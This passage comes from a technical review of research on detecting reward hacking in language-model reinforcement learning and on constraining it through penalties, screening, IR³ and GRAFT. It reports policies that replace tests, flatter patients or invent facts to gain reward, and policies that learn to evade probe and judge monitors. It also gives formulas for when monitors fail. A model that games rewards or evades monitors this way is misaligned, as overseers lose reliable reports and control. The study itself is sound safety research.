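The estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Four of the six fell inside the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average when it ran on the same Qwen model, so the specialised tools and search procedure seem to help. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, raised no alert on three of the six runs. It also read about a seventeenth as much text, so the comparison does not show how much looking across steps helps.

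The agent was less reliable at naming exploits. The researchers did not score the names, but only four of the six describe the planted feature. The agent called the "feel free" closing "length inflation", even though its evidence pointed to the phrase, and a developer who acted on the name alone would penalise long answers. When Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet, it gave recognisable names to all six features, including "feel-free-to-ask tail boilerplate" for the "feel free" closing. But its onset estimates were less accurate, so an accurate onset estimate is weak evidence that a model has understood the exploit.

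One investigation used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents, which is negligible next to the cost of training. Claude Code cost about $1.55 with Claude Opus or Sonnet but only six cents with the Qwen model, so most of the saving came from the cheaper model. Cutting tool calls isn't worth the small saving, because the results get worse. An agent allowed very few tool calls placed the start of the exploit near the end of the log on several runs, and it usually raised no alert on the layout run.

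### What the agent leaves to people

These experiments automate part of the work under favourable conditions. The planted features were mostly words, layouts and stock phrases, which leave countable traces, and some of the agent's tools check for signs of known shortcuts. Each run had a single planted feature, whereas a real judge may have several weaknesses. The researchers left out two runs in which the policy ignored the planted feature, so every run in the test contained an exploit and the false-alarm rate is unknown.

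The agent also read finished logs. In the successful searches, it could work backwards from late answers, where the exploit was obvious, but those answers would not exist yet during live training. The experiments therefore show that the agent can find step 91 afterwards, but they don't show whether it would flag the exploit soon after that step. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict the onset before training starts, which is a different problem.

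Results were more mixed in a run with no planted exploit. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Language models summarised the games and proposed ways the policy's behaviour had changed. When the researchers tested these proposals, only 3 of 14 helped other models distinguish excerpts from early and late in training. The excerpts were short, which put proposals about long-term strategy at a disadvantage.

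Yan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to analyse the text of the games. After they grouped related features, 26 of 29 proposals passed the same test. One feature showed the policy sending duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each. They followed this up by hand and found that the policy had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

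Wang, Hao and colleagues leave turning an alert into a constraint on training to future work. Kezendirane's labelling method suggests a way to confirm the exploit before that step, by undoing the suspected manipulation and computing the score again. For a rubric judge, that could mean deleting the closing phrase from a sample of answers and rescoring them. An agent could probably run this test itself, and the result would not depend on the name it had chosen for the exploit.

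Transcripts alone may not be enough to identify exploits by agents that work with software. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, trajectory and outcome of each of 40 runs, and its verdicts were only 36.4% accurate, worse than guessing. The paper's own labels also relied on the grader's source code, a record of what reached the reward, and the environment's configuration. A detection agent would need access to these too, especially to separate exploits from judge failures and environment errors, as the production system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) tries to do.

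The simplest way to use a new discovery is to add it to a monitor's instructions, but this can make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope and added them to the prompts of several monitors. The weakest monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved slightly, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, caught only 58% of hacks, down from 86%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular patterns at the expense of its broader reasoning. An automated system would therefore have to retest its monitor on other kinds of hack each time it added an exploit.

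## How is a detected exploit turned into a constraint on training?

When a monitor flags a rollout, the training program can alter the reward, exclude the rollout from training, stop the policy from taking the exploiting action again, or let the rollout update only part of the model.

### What each option does to the update

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight attempts at a programming task. Two pass honestly, two pass through an exploit that the monitor flags, and four fail honestly. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

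| Option | Reward for the exploit | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Gating (reward × 0.3) | 0.3 | +1.65 | −0.06 | −0.80 |
| Zeroed reward | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| Screening | None | +1.41 | No update | −0.71 |

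A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, use a simple version in which a real solution earns 1, a detected hack earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0. They tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75. In the table, a penalty of 0.5 leaves the exploit above the group's average, so GRPO still reinforces it. If honest attempts pass with probability q and the monitor catches the exploit with probability d, the exploit pays better than honest work whenever

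1 − d·p > q

If the monitor catches every hack, a penalty of 0.5 therefore works only once honest attempts pass more than half the time. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better in Khalifa and colleagues' tests, but they also take away more reward when a monitor flags an honest solution by mistake.

Gating multiplies the reward by a number that falls as the monitor's suspicion score rises. At the extreme, the number is zero and the exploit earns the same reward as an honest failure, whereas a large penalty makes it earn less than a failure.

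Screening removes the flagged rollout from the group, so the update neither encourages nor discourages the exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that giving the policy more information about the monitor's verdicts suppresses hacking better but more often teaches the policy to evade the monitor. Developers can also screen data before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. When they removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero.

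A hard ban makes an action impossible. Engineers can impose one through the environment, by deleting a project's history or closing its network connection. A program can also impose one on the policy, by setting the forbidden action's probability to zero before each action is selected. Because the policy never takes the action, it does not learn to avoid it, and the exploit may return when the ban ends.

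The last option keeps the reward and the rollout but limits which of the model's weights the resulting update can change, or in which direction.

### IR³: finding and limiting the hacking part of a reward

All of these options assume that a monitor can recognise the exploit. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from a trained policy's behaviour. The aim is to identify what the policy learned to pursue, then retrain it without the unwanted part. The method needs answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF, but not the original reward model.

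The method assumes that the trained policy πE and the original policy π₀ are related by

πE(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ) / β) / Z(x)

where x is a prompt, τ is an answer, R is the unknown reward, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible policy under a KL penalty has this form. If training made an answer much more common, its reward must have been high.

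Calculating Z would mean adding up every possible answer, so the researchers turn the problem into a guessing game, which they call contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. A new network sees one answer from the trained policy and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained policy's answer. It gives each answer a score R, and its probability of choosing answer i is

exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

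For example, if it gives the trained policy's answer a score of 2 and the other four answers a score of 0, it picks the trained policy's answer with probability 65%. Z cancels out of this calculation, and the scores serve as the recovered reward.

To check the result, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and compared each with its recovered version, finding rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers to the original policies' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

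The next step uses a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features. Because the network's last step is linear, the reward becomes a sum:

R = Σᵢ ωᵢ fᵢ + c

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, ωᵢ is how much the reward pays for it, and c is a constant. The researchers then need 100 to 500 answers that they already know to be hacks. For each feature they calculate

H = (average contribution on the hacks − usual average) / usual standard deviation

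A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on the hacks and H is above 2. For example, a feature for needless caveats might usually contribute 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contribute 0.9 on the hacks. That is three standard deviations above normal, so H is 3 and the feature goes into the hacking part, R_hack. A feature for answering the question might contribute 1.5 on the hacks and 1.4 normally, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its H is 0.33, so it stays in the clean part, R_clean.

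On a task where the policy had learned to write overlong answers, the method found 22 hacking features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding. The size of R_hack separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three tasks. The original reward and simple rules such as answer length had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.79.

Beigi and colleagues tested four repairs. The first trains the policy on R_clean alone. The second subtracts a fixed multiple of R_hack. The third maximises R_clean while keeping the average R_hack below a ceiling ε, typically 10% to 20% of R_hack's original level. The fourth avoids reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the best one with a low R_hack, and fine-tunes the policy on the answers it kept.

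The repair with a ceiling adjusts its own penalty. In effect the policy trains on R_clean − λ·R_hack, and after each measurement the program updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[R_hack] − ε))

E[R_hack] is the average over recent answers, and α sets how fast λ moves. Take α = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and a starting λ of 0, with these illustrative measurements:

| Step | E[R_hack] | Calculation | New λ |
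|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) | 0.55 |

The penalty rises while hacking is above the ceiling and relaxes when it falls below.

In the experiments, the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.45 with the ceiling and to 0.41 with the fixed penalty. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8% and 8.2% respectively, and the policies still refused about 91% of harmful ones. InfoRM, the compressed reward model described earlier, reduced the gap only to 1.08. The self-adjusting multiplier did about as well as a well-chosen fixed penalty, so its advantage is that nobody has to choose the penalty. That would matter more in a long training run, where the right penalty may change.

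IR³ works only after training has finished, and someone has to supply examples of known hacks. A new exploit that worked through other features would increase R_clean without affecting λ. The log-reading agent from the previous section might supply the examples. Its names are unreliable, but that would matter less here because IR³ does not use them.

### GRAFT: sending exploits to parameters that can be deleted

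If a monitor misses an exploit, the exploit keeps its full reward despite any penalty or screen. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn. GRAFT is a form of gradient routing, which sends the update from each training example to a chosen part of a network.

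Before reinforcement learning starts, the researchers add two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of the model and keep the original weights fixed. The "retain" adapter is meant to learn the task, and the "forget" adapter is meant to learn the exploits. Both are active while the model writes its rollouts. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

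The doubling compensates for the missing update to the retain adapter, so the policy gains nothing by switching to an exploit that the monitor cannot detect. Without the doubling, the policy would learn flagged exploits more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a kind of reward.

The retain adapter has to work alone after training, so the researchers also train it alone on a small number of extra rollouts, which they call anchor rollouts. In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, these came from separate programming problems without a loophole.

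That experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, which Khalifa and colleagues built. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. Ward and colleagues deliberately limited their monitor so that it caught only the replaced tests.

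With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing tests but removed the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. A developer who saw only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags would have concluded that the policy wasn't hacking. Under GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of rollouts, compared with 4.7% for the starting model, and solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems. Exploits the monitor could not see never became common. When the researchers updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, the policy still hacked in about 22%, so most of the improvement came from the routing.

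The forget adapter also absorbed a related exploit that it had not been trained on. On hackable versions of LeetCode problems, the model with both adapters hacked in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the visible test's expected answer into its code. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, close to the starting model's 11.5%.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, it answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor recognises every word except "indeed". When detected exploits were penalised, the policy learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT hacked less than every other method tested, including penalties and screening. It often still reduced hacking substantially when the monitor flagged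 only a tenth of the exploits it could recognise, but it often did worse on the task. In these environments the researchers also penalised flagged anchor rollouts, so the monitor did slightly affect the reward.

The last experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models attempting command-line tasks, instead of using reinforcement learning. Half the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They trained one model per method and tested each on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never hacked, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most of the models hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

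Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why GRAFT stops exploits that the monitor misses. In Countdown-Code, the policy was already earning easy rewards by replacing tests, so it had little to gain from other exploits. That cannot explain the results in toy environments where the policy kept using undetected exploits during training. There, the forget adapter may have learned something general about hacking, leaving the retain adapter less to learn. The evidence for this is weak, and GRAFT doesn't always stop undetected exploits. When the researchers swapped the detected and undetected words in a toy addition task, the finished policy hacked about 60% of the time.

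GRAFT also fails if the policy stops attempting the task honestly, because it then has no honest rollouts to learn from. The policy also continues to hack during training. The tests could not show the danger of this because hacking is harmless in an arithmetic game, but it can do harm in an environment where agents can reach real systems, as in the Hugging Face incident.

Ward and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks with a single answer and simple monitors with deliberate blind spots. They chose environments in which penalties were known to fail. They did not test a language model as the monitor, which would make less regular mistakes. They also did not test a monitor that starts detecting an exploit halfway through training. By then the retain adapter might already have learned the exploit, in which case deleting the forget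 adapter would not remove it.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the direction of learning and needs no monitor. The researchers first train a model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if the recorded direction were east, an update of three steps east and four steps north would become three steps east.

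The researchers tested this on a three-billion-parameter model, using maths problems with leaked answers. Under ordinary training, the true reward fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. With five trusted directions it was still 0.53, slightly above the best score that ordinary training had reached. The method delayed hacking but did not always prevent it, and allowing more directions gave the policy more room to cheat. The study is preliminary and covers only one task. The researchers also report early positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures.

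### Penalties that teach inaction

A penalty can also encourage the policy to do nothing. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail and two receive −1 for a forbidden action. Those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, whether they tried hard or did nothing. On a task that the policy cannot yet solve, every group looks like this, so the safest behaviour is to stop acting.

Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, using five different reward signals with three runs each. One signal penalised steps that Lean rejected but gave no reward for progress or a finished proof, and the success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Models trained on the three signals without a penalty kept proving theorems in every run. With the fifth signal,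 which combined the penalty with a reward for progress, performance collapsed in two runs and reached full success in one.

Li and Shi's remedy attaches the penalty to the particular action that broke a rule and keeps the reward for the outcome. They give four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because a policy that does nothing makes no unproductive moves.
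2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the policy sometimes takes the correct action, if necessary by showing it a few scripted examples, and do not let a learned judge decide whether it complied.

In a test of this approach on command-line tasks with Qwen3-4B, a penalty on destructive commands reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the policy had not become passive. But the model solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the test cannot show whether the penalty would reduce success for a more capable model.

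The fourth rule is difficult to follow for exploits, because many of the detectors in earlier sections are learned models. Li and Shi tried using a copy of the policy as the judge. It caught every violation, and about 94% of its flags were correct, yet training on its penalties left the policy with 0.94 violations per attempt and no successes. The same penalties from a fixed program gave 0.38 violations per attempt and an average success rate of 0.33. However, there were only three runs, and the average success rate and its reported spread match one successful run and two failed ones, so the comparison is weak evidence.

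Instructions can have a similar side effect. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict prompt against changing the tests, hacking fell, but so did the true success rate, which reached zero. A developer who watches only the hacking rate would miss both kinds of failure.

Li and Shi wrote most of their penalties by hand. On one set of file-handling tasks, they replaced these penalties with three general rules based on error codes and on whether each tool observes, changes, checks or finishes something, and the policy learned almost as efficiently. They leave open how to discover new constraints automatically.

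### Rules that confirm themselves

A program that writes its own constraints also has to decide when to withdraw them. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) describes an experiment in which a program learned its rules from behaviour that the same rules had already shaped. The experiment used small networks and the simple control task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The rules recorded the policy's own habits rather than exploits, but the updating problem is the same.

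The program sorted the cart's situations into types. If the policy had taken one action in a type of situation at least eight times, and at least 70% of the time, the program made that action a rule. The policy then had to take that action whenever that type of situation came up. Every 50 training episodes, the program counted all the actions again and updated its rules.

Suppose the policy meets a situation ten times and moves left in eight of them, so moving left becomes the rule. If the situation comes up another 100 times, the policy moves left every time, bringing the total to 108 out of 110, or 98%. Moving right might have worked better, but the program no longer tries it and so gets no evidence about it.

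Across eight runs and six rounds of updates, the program retracted no rules and changed no forced actions. On average, the rules had produced 68% of the observations behind the final set of rules. The rules also stopped the policy from learning where they applied, because the learning algorithm multiplies the log of an action's probability by the return, and a forced action has probability 1, whose log is 0. So between 37% and 74% of training steps contributed nothing to the update.

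With the rules in force, three runs improved and five got worse, including all four that had reached 500 without rules. The average score fell from 327 to 272. Liu then tested the trained networks with the rules switched off. The average was lower still, at 225, but one network scored 486 alone and only 96 when the rules overrode it. Testing only with the rules in force would not have shown that they were lowering this network's score.

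A constraint against an exploit could remove the evidence needed to evaluate that constraint. If a program bans commands that search a project's history, later rollouts contain no such searches, so they cannot be used to check whether the ban also blocks honest debugging. If an exploit disappears from penalised rollouts, a program might treat the penalty as no longer needed, even though the penalty is what prevents the exploit.

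A constraint that updates itself needs evidence from outside the behaviour it has constrained. A developer could run a small share of rollouts in isolation with the constraint off and keep them out of training. Tests that the policy can't edit would also help, as would a fixed collection of known exploits. GRAFT produces some of this evidence as it runs, because the policy keeps using the exploit while the forget adapter is active. IR³'s multiplier can fall as well as rise, because the policy can still produce hacking answers and the program measures the policy's output. But the method's list of hacking features comes from the original examples, so a developer would need new examples from outside the loop to extend it.

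## How long does a fixed monitor work while the policy trains against it?

Penalties, gating and screening work only while the monitor's flags stay accurate, but training rewards the policy for any hacks the monitor misses. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising a model for what a monitor sees in its written reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing without stopping the hacking.

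Wong and colleagues tested ordinary monitors in 670 runs, ten for each set-up. In their main task, a simple monitor usually failed within a single training run.

### Three tasks with a loophole

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO. At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, without written reasoning. They ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

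| Task | What earns reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the test function |
| Medical questions | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's own guess | Agree with the patient |
| Biographies | Detail (which counts double), accuracy and writing quality | Invent facts |

The exploit never earned more reward than a good honest answer, but the policy learned it anyway. In the coding task, every run without a monitor ended with the policy hacking. An earlier forum post by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), reports that the starting model used or attempted the coding exploit in 0.09% of answers, so training produced nearly all of the hacking.

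Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe trained on separate datasets about a related behaviour, such as deception for the coding task. The other was a language model judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general and how the task was scored, but not the loophole. In the coding task, each flag subtracted 3 from the policy's reward, which cancelled the reward for passing. A run counted as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the policy's success rate fell below half the starting model's.

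### What happened to simple penalties

The policy still hacked in most coding runs under either monitor. The policy trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than policies trained without the loophole.

The policies learned to evade both monitors. In every penalty run with the probe, the policy first exploited weaknesses that the probe had from the beginning. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal activity also changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The researchers measured this change by running the same answers through the starting model and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift. A negative value means that the probe scores the same text as less suspicious after training.

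Testing only the final policy would not reveal this order, which matters when choosing a repair. A weakness present from the start calls for new examples, while drift calls for refitting the probe to the current model.

In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. The estimates are imprecise, but a second judge kept in reserve may offer less protection than a developer would expect. Probes seem to differ, since those that read distant layers of the network and played no part in the penalty showed little or no negative drift.

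Wong and colleagues also built an automatic pipeline to find features of answers that are associated with the judge's mistakes. An AI agent proposes features by comparing rollouts from around the time hacking broke out with a control set, then merges duplicates. Another model checks a larger sample of rollouts for each remaining feature. The pipeline produced 80 features, and the researchers removed eight by hand. They could test 68 of the remaining 72, along with two text measures of their own, and 37 of these 70 were related to the judge's accuracy on hacks.

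All those correlations were weak, so no single feature explains the failures. The researchers did not feed the results back into the judge. That would be a natural next step, but it would need testing, because adding examples of cheating to a strong monitor's prompt made the monitor worse in the Hodoscope experiments.

### Random errors and the break-even point

Wong and colleagues tested how much of the failure came from inaccuracy by building artificial monitors from the coding task's true labels, flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of them at random. The 90% and 70% accurate monitors matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the policy learned.

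The paper explains the 90% case by comparing the expected rewards for hacking and for honest work. The general rule below is not in the paper, but it follows from the same rewards. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, equal for hacks and honest answers, and let p be the share of problems that the policy solves honestly. A hack earns 3 for passing and 0.5 for compiling, and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it:

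hacking = 3.5 − 3a

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 if it succeeds, and loses 3 if the monitor flags it by mistake:

honest work = 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a)

Honest work therefore pays better when

a > 1 − p/2

With a solve rate of p = 0.35, roughly the rate when hacking breaks out, and a monitor accuracy of a = 0.9, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25, as in the paper. At that solve rate, honest work earns more than hacking only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. But the starting model solves only about 20% of the training problems, and at p = 0.2 the monitor must be more than 90% accurate. At exactly 90%, both strategies earn 0.8.

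The average solve rate also obscures what happens on the hardest problems. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and p is 0 on a problem the policy cannot solve. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earns 0.8 on such a problem and an honest failure only 0.2. *Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in much the same way, when hacks that a 90% accurate monitor missed raised the average reward for hacking above that for other answers.

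Real monitors make the two kinds of error at different rates. If d is the share of hacks that the monitor catches and f the share of honest answers that it flags, the condition becomes

d − f > 1 − p

The next table applies this condition to the accuracy Wong and colleagues measured on a fixed set of coding answers before training. The last column is again a calculation that is not in the paper.

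| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Solve rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on deception data | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84% | 11.1% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 18% |

The probe missed so many hacks from the start that it would probably have failed even if the policy had never learned to evade it. With the Qwen3 235B judge, hacking and honest attempts earned about the same reward at the solve rate where hacking broke out, so even a small loss of accuracy would favour hacking.

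The formula assumes that d stays the same throughout training. This holds if the monitor's errors are random, because then no kind of hack is safer than another. But a real monitor's misses tend to have something in common. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the 10% it misses are all of one kind. If the policy shifts to that kind, the monitor catches nothing and every hack earns the full 3.5. The monitor would still catch 90% of the hacks in the test set, but the policy no longer writes the same mix of hacks.

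Other studies agree that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit from measurements taken before training. It measured how exposed each weakness was, and this predicted exploitation with an AUROC 0.595 higher than the judge's static accuracy did. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, static accuracy must have scored about 0.4 or less, which is worse than chance. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also cites work in which policies still hacked the more accurate verifiers of maths answers, especially after fine-tuning.

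### How strongly to apply the monitor

If the monitor cannot be made more accurate, a developer can make each flag cost more. With a penalty of size c, the same calculation gives

a > 1/2 + 3(1 − p)/(2c)

At p = 0.2, doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 lowers the required accuracy from 90% to 70%. Halving the penalty from 3 to 1.5 raises the required accuracy to 130%, so even a perfect monitor would fail.

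Wong and colleagues tested screening, a fixed penalty for flagged answers, and a progressive penalty that grows with the monitor's suspicion score, so most answers lose some reward. They tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for passing, and varied the threshold for a flag.

To put these set-ups on one scale, the researchers defined monitor reward dominance, the average over the first 20 steps of

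|monitor's penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for passing|)

If answers earn about 1.1 on average for compiling and passing, and the monitor subtracts about 0.3, the dominance is roughly 0.27. The policy hardly ever hacks in the first 20 steps, so most penalties then fall on honest answers. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often the monitor raises false alarms and how large the penalty is for each.

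Runs with higher dominance hacked less often (r = −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all, and the policy hacked under them without needing to evade the monitor first. Higher dominance also went with more drift in the probe runs, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24), so dominance explains only a small part of the differences in drift.

The heaviest penalties caused a different failure. With a progressive probe penalty at twice the reward for passing, the policy stopped making serious attempts at the problems in 40% of runs. The penalty reduced the reward for almost every honest answer, but it reduced the reward less for some worthless answers, which therefore earned more. This resembles the inaction trap that Li and Shi found in theorem proving. The failure was rare across the whole study, occurring in 12 of 670 runs, and two of those cases came from a different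 reward scheme rather than a monitor.

The rate of hacking is not enough to judge a monitor, because a monitor can get worse even when the policy isn't hacking. In one run in which the policy never hacked, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of answers at first, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing, and its detection rate on a fixed set of known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. This decline was not visible in the rollouts, but the probe would have missed about half of any such hacks that appeared later. A developer can catch the decline by regularly running a fixed set of known hacks through the current model.

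### Why screening can fail with perfect labels

Screening completely prevented drift in the probe runs, but the policy could still exploit the probe's existing weaknesses, and in some runs it hacked. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

Screening with the true labels, which removes every successful hack, also failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in training with full reward, and failed attempts to cheat that still compiled stayed in with a smaller reward. Replacing the tests therefore became more common, and so did successful hacks.

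Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using a number puzzle where the policy could cheat by opening a forbidden file. When they filtered out every rollout that opened the file, only one run in three avoided cheating.

Heavy screening can also give the hacks that get through more influence on training. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts. The few remaining hacks then made up a large part of each update, and hacking became the dominant behaviour.

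### Stronger judges and easier problems

Wong and colleagues compared four judges whose accuracy before training ranged from 85% to 92%. Judges with higher scores on a general capability index lost less accuracy during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B started with almost identical error rates, yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. The difference must come from how much accuracy each judge lost as the policy's answers changed, or from chance differences between runs.

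Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a clearer benefit on tasks without a checkable answer. Policies trained with reasoning judges did well according to a stronger "gold-standard" judge, while those trained with ordinary judges did not. But the successful policies had partly learned to write adversarial answers, which also scored well on a widely used chatbot benchmark, so the gold-standard judge may have overrated them too. The paper recommends that developers keep updating their judges, for example with new prompts, rubrics or adversarial training.

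Easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. The standard training set had a starting solve rate of 20%, and every unmonitored run on it hacked. On a set of the same size with a starting solve rate of 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and those runs started hacking about 70 steps later. By the break-even rule, raising the starting solve rate p from 0.2 to 0.49 lowers the accuracy a monitor needs from 90% to about 76%. The researchers doubled the length of the runs on the easier set to check whether hacking was only delayed, and the rates barely changed.

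Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, reached a similar conclusion with two other small models on a nearly identical coding task. The policies first tried to cheat and failed, went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps, then cheated successfully. Easier problems prevented the return to cheating for Phi-4-mini but not for Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them. Cheating returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, which is direct evidence that a shortage of honest reward drives hacking.

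A penalty from a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, greatly reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The final hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Putting the changes together

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitor's threshold so that it caught more hacks, used easier prompts, replaced the judge with a stronger one, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

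| Task and monitor | Simple version | Improved version, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in hacking | Hacking down 22.4 points, performance down 1.2 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Hacking down 23.2 points, no loss of performance |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Hacking down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Hacking down 86.2 points |

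In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of policies trained without the loophole. On a fixed test set, the improved probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of honest answers. The policy still lost little ability. Screening out honest answers wastes training data, but it does not teach the policy that they were wrong.

The probe did poorly on biographies because its training data did not match the policy's hacks. It caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training dataset but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The judge suppressed the invented facts but did not fully restore accuracy. Without a monitor, the share of claims that a fact-checking model could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. With the improved judge, it rose to 32%, compared with 49% in training without the loophole.

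The abstract of the earlier conference version, also by Wong and colleagues, reported that the improved monitors cut hacking "from 70-100% to 0%". The November 2026 version reports only that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training, and that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. All of these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning, on tasks where the researchers already knew the loophole.

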